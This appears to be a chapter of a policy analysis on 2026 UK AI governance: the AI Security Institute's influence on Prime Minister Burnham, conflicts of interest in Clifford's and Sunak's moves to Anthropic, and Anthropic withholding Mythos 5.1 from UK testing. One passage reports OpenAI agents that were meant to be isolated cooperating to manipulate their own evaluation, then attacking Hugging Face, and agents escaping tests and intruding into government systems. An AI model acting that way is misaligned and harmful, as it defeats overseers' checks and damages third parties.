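The change began before the letter. Burnham had made his G20 promise two months earlier, although he described it to MPs as a promise about AI in general. On 23 September Narayan called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority" in its approach to AI. Ministers often say similar things about any risk, but he had not put it that way in July. The Budget had set aside the £500 million for frontier testing and cyber defence before Burnham spoke.

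The letter probably did not cause the announcement of 30 November either. It arrived on a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon No 10 had four principles, a name for the agreement, a new Cabinet committee and a role for the institute in the Miami talks. No 10 published its press release and the letter ten minutes apart, and the institute published its explanatory paper the same day. A government could hardly have prepared all this overnight, so No 10 and the institute more likely planned the announcement together, with the letter as part of it.

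The directors could still have influenced Burnham earlier. In the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come from conversations with the AI companies, from the institute and from other leaders. This is the best direct evidence that the institute mattered, but it is also the kind of thing a prime minister would say anyway, since an expert body gives a political decision more authority.

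A good deal of evidence points to the influence of events. In July, groups of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began to cooperate. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September. According to ai-monitor's summary of her letter, about 1,200 agents spent five days manipulating their own evaluation, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether developers had to report such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

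Warnings from inside the industry began at about the same time. Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement in early September. A month later he told New York City councillors that the companies were being "extremely reckless", according to the Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). By November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had concluded that AI agents had damaged public trust by escaping from tests and intruding into government systems. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office.

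AI was also becoming better at hacking. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and newer models were improving faster still. Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He would have heard that figure whoever ran the institute, because it came from GCHQ's side of government.

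Concern also rose in other countries, where British advisers had no obvious influence. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026) responded on 28 September to a joint statement by heads of state, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. If several governments became more worried in the same few weeks, the most likely cause is something they all saw. Burnham would very likely have said something about AI safety that autumn even if Labour had never rehired de Zoete.

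Burnham's four principles do not suggest the institute's influence either. Byrne told him they echoed the committee's report, which also covered incident reporting and independent checks. The main difference is that the committee wanted legal powers, whereas Burnham asked the companies to be open and offered them the institute's help. De Zoete and Burnikell may have preferred this voluntary approach, but the government had its own reasons to avoid a law.

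The summit-era people had a clearer effect on what Burnham could offer. Many governments could worry about self-improving AI, but few had a team that could test whether one model would catch another breaking the rules. Burnham could promise draft standards within a fortnight because the institute already existed, and he gave Sunak credit for founding it. This influence comes from work done in 2023 and three years of hiring and testing since, and depends little on who became director in August 2026.

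The dates do not separate the two explanations. De Zoete took over in August, between the Hugging Face attack and Burnham's G20 promise, so any change that September could be due to him or to the incident. Leung's career does not help either. She was in No 10 when Burnham chose a remit centred on growth, and she left just as ministers began to talk more about safety. If her presence had been decisive, one would expect the reverse, though she may have spent her last months arguing for the change.

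It is also hard to separate the influence of people from that of events, because prime ministers learn about many events from officials. Burnham could read about Hugging Face in a newspaper, but not about what the institute's unpublished tests had found or which of a dozen alarming reports its researchers took seriously. The directors may have had the most influence through what they chose to tell him. Establishing that would require knowing what they told him between August and November, who first suggested the letter, and whether he decided to leave out anything they asked for, such as a legal right to test models.

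## Moves to AI companies and the conflicts of interest they raised

Clifford owned shares in dozens of technology companies while he advised Starmer on AI in 2025. The UK government register lists about 40 companies he had invested in directly, four more he held through a partnership, and six private funds. Some of these companies could expect to gain from a national push on AI, such as Helsing, which makes AI systems for armed forces, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which runs a market in computing power. He was also still chief executive of his investment firm, Entrepreneur First. The register does not give the size of any holding, so outsiders cannot tell which ones mattered to him financially.

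### What the conditions required

DSIT let Clifford keep nearly all of these investments. In return, he accepted restrictions covering any company that did a significant part of its business in AI, AI safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure. While he was adviser, he could not invest in more of these companies or take part in decisions to buy or sell. He needed written permission from the department's permanent secretary (its most senior official) to change the size of a holding. He also could not take part in any public procurement decision.

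Clifford had to sell only his shares in Faculty, at no more than their value when he signed the terms. He had sold them all by late February 2025. Hogarth had agreed to a broader sale in 2023. The difference is understandable, because Hogarth was going to run the body that tested AI models, but it left Clifford with a financial interest in the industry he was advising on.

The terms were stricter about trading than about advice. A general clause required Clifford to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. Taken literally, it would have barred him from much of his job, since cheaper computing power or quicker planning permission for data centres helps almost every AI company. He and the officials presumably applied the clause only to decisions about particular companies. The department relied on him to notice and report conflicts, and not to share confidential information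 with the entrepreneurs he coached.

These conditions applied to the adviser's post, but the register lists none for the summer of 2024, when Clifford was writing the Action Plan, although DSIT officials were supposed to help him with conflicts of interest. The plan called for a government unit to invest in British AI companies, and he was himself an investor in some.

There is a reasonable defence of taking advice from an investor like Clifford. A government that wants to know how AI companies raise money and hire people has to ask those who have done it, and most of them own shares. Clifford's main business was also public knowledge. The chair of the Commons science committee introduced him as chief executive of Entrepreneur First at the November 2023 hearing, according to the UK Parliament transcript. No public evidence shows that he steered a decision toward a company he owned. If his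 investments influenced his advice, they would have made him favour British start-ups. His critics in 2026 instead complained that he had gone to work for one of the American companies those start-ups had to compete with.

### Clifford's job at Anthropic

On 31 July 2026, a year after Clifford stopped advising Starmer, officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic. He was still chair of ARIA, and much of the research it funds involves AI. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told MPs that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August the business department's interim permanent secretary agreed that Clifford could keep both jobs. He would have to withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and make sure the company gained no advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

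Clifford's appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September. According to The Stack, he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America as part of a policy team of 70. He said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

Anthropic defended the arrangement the same day. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, the company said that ARIA and the business department had agreed to it, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and on spending within research programmes. ARIA was already an Anthropic customer and held commercial licences with it and other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic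 said Clifford had no part in its licence negotiations with ARIA and could not see them.

On 4 September Onwurah, the science committee's chair, wrote to Narayan that the two jobs created a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone step aside from certain decisions. The House of Commons published the letter, in which she also asked about the Hugging Face attack.

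Clifford decided to resign on Sunday 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, Times Higher Education reported. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since he may have seen that his position had become untenable without anyone telling him to go.

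A second committee got involved on the day of the announcement. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, to publish the department's assessments and to say whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. Byrne also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

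Reynolds asked Clifford to stay at ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For two months, therefore, he was both chair of ARIA, a public research funder, and an executive of one of its suppliers.

McDonald answered Onwurah on 18 September, the date she had set. ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the transition and would report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector if they might benefit Anthropic disproportionately. These rules look tighter than the August ones, at least as McDonald summarised them, even though the August rules were meant for a chair who was staying on. This suggests that officials had first thought too narrowly about the conflict or had become more cautious once MPs were watching.

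McDonald did not enclose the assessment or answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious to manage. He said officials would look at ways to strengthen the new department's handling of such cases. His letter dealt only with ARIA. Clifford was still vice-chair of the AI Security Institute's advisory board in July 2025, and neither McDonald nor the two committees said whether he still held that seat when he joined a company whose models the institute tests.

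The most specific criticism came from Tom Darling, who runs The New Contract, a group that campaigns on AI and jobs. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke*, he pointed out that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026. Stepping aside from decisions about Anthropic would not solve this problem, because Clifford could learn what a start-up was worth in a discussion unrelated to Anthropic. The August terms forbade him to use such knowledge for Anthropic, but a breach would have been very hard to prove.

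Tom Brake, of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, was more worried about the government's bargaining position. He told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. The Next Web stressed that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper.

### Sunak's post and the uneven rules

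Sunak had joined Anthropic about a year before Clifford, as a paid, part-time senior adviser. As a former minister, he first had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), then the watchdog for jobs taken after leaving government. ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025) called him "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit and noted that some of his policies could be seen as helping companies like Anthropic.

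The committee did not think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic, and his only recorded meeting with the company was a round table with several AI executives in May 2023. He had been out of office for 14 months. He said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

ACOBA still imposed strict limits until July 2026, two years after Sunak left office. He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts, or make the first contact with the government on its behalf. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it would keep his role separate from any lobbying. After the limits ended, he still could not use privileged information from his time as prime minister, and a separate rule bans MPs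 from paid lobbying.

The conditions from Clifford's year as adviser restricted him for only ten weeks after he left, and only in his work as an investor. He had to keep out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions and could not advise its AI companies. These limits had expired by mid-October 2025. If the ministers' rules had covered unpaid advisers, he would have faced a similar two-year ban and could not have dealt with the British government on Anthropic's behalf until the end of July 2027.

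| Post | Rule on a job at an AI company | Summit-era case |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Must seek official advice for two years after leaving office | Sunak could join Anthropic but not lobby for it until July 2026 |
| Senior civil servant or special adviser | The most senior must apply for advice for two years after leaving | Would probably cover Ilott if he left for a company |
| Unpaid adviser | A lasting duty of confidentiality, plus any terms in the letter of appointment | Clifford had ten weeks of limits on his investment work |
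| Chair of a public body | Must declare and manage conflicts while in post | Clifford needed the department's agreement to keep the ARIA post |

The rules depend on a person's formal status, which poorly reflects what they know or whom they have met. Sunak had more authority than Clifford and saw more secrets, but Clifford's job in 2025 included being the government's ambassador to the leading AI companies. Darling wants a legally binding waiting period for anyone who moves from making policy to the companies it affects. This would close the gap in the rules for unpaid advisers, though it might also discourage people from taking short, unpaid posts.

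Most of the other summit-era advisers and officials moved from companies into government. Leung left OpenAI in 2023 for a government body that tests its models, and civil service rules did not stop her from working on OpenAI's products. She did not join a company when she gave up her full-time posts in September 2026. Hogarth and de Zoete had been investors before they took their posts, and both were still at the institute that autumn. Clifford's move was an exception in this group, although George Osborne, a former chancellor, had gone to OpenAI, and Sunak also had a role at Microsoft.

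### The model that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the day before it announced Clifford's appointment. Only approved partners could use the model, which has relaxed safeguards. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the AI Security Institute before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. This was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

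Because testing was voluntary, the institute had no legal right to complain. In April it had found that an earlier version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Without access to the new version, it could not tell ministers before release how much more dangerous the model had become.

The government avoided criticising the company. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the report in the Commons on 9 September, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

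Anthropic gave no public reason at first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that British officials feared American companies were becoming protectionist. The officials had grounds for concern, because on 12 June the US government had banned everyone but American nationals from using two of Anthropic's new models, including foreign staff at American companies. It lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

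On 24 September Politico explained the decision more fully, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure the country's own systems first, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) noted that Anthropic's launch announcement had already mentioned working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. It is not clear whether the White House made its request before 1 September, so the original decision may have been partly Anthropic's own.

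The dispute ended on 12 October, when Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for it himself. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). It is unclear whether the institute tested Mythos 5.1.

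The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer for testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute, doubted that Britain could rely on its institute for more than another two years, because the US government increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset. If McBride is right, a British law requiring tests would not solve the problem, since American companies that refused them would be obeying their own government. Such a law would work better on companies that simply preferred not to be tested.

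Parliament also depends on the companies' consent to see their internal information. Anthropic had let METR examine internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. When Byrne asked for the full report, Anthropic refused because competitors could use the parts it had removed (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). It accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a copy in confidence.

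### What Britain and the companies gained

People who defend careers spanning government and AI companies argue that these careers gave Britain knowledge and access it could not have had otherwise. The best example is from 2022, when Clifford's contact with Hoffman led to a meeting between Altman and Sunak. No official had a similar connection at the time. Leung later brought direct experience of how OpenAI made decisions, which few civil servants could have acquired any other way.

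The EU's cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks, and still did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. The British institute had tested the first Mythos model by April. The EU has a larger market and binding rules, so these cannot explain Britain's head start. Personal connections might explain it, but so might the quality of the institute's testers, whose results are useful to the companies. The two explanations overlap because the institute hired some of its experts from those companies.

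In the September dispute, Britain did not get the model even though Anthropic already employed Sunak and was about to announce Clifford's appointment. Britain regained access through talks between governments. This is evidence against relying on personal connections, but the dispute is little guide to their value in ordinary times, because connections inside a company could hardly have overruled the White House. Clearer evidence would be a company giving Britain, at a former colleague's request, something it had refused other governments. No such case after 2022 is public.

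Critics argue, by contrast, that these careers made policy more favourable to the companies. The timing of some decisions looks suspicious. DSIT signed its non-binding agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, a month after Clifford became adviser. It covered public services, security research, data on jobs and support for British start-ups. That July, Clark told MPs that DSIT was working with Anthropic and other frontier companies through the Sovereign AI Unit, which Clifford had proposed. Darling's group later found through freedom of information requests that more than a third of the Sovereign AI money had gone to companies with American owners.

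These decisions suited American companies, but they do not show that Clifford favoured Anthropic. The unit also worked with Anthropic's competitors, ministers wanted foreign investment regardless of who advised them, and Clifford joined the company 13 months after leaving the adviser's post. Nobody has produced evidence that he was expecting the job while he advised Starmer. Supporting the charge would require records of what he recommended about particular companies, which meetings he withdrew from, and whether officials disagreed with him. The government has published his interests and conditions but no such records.

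Labour's failure to pass its promised law probably benefited the companies more than any partnership agreement did, though it is less clear what the companies wanted. In early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI safety legislation that included a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, according to White. That same week, Reynolds rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Amodei might well have opposed the law Labour had in mind, but Anthropic, which hired both Sunak and Clifford, was publicly asking for more regulation than the British government was willing to impose.

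The government's dependence on AI companies may explain more than its advisers' careers do. A minister who feared losing access to the companies' models would have a reason to go easy on them even if nobody in his department had ever worked for one.
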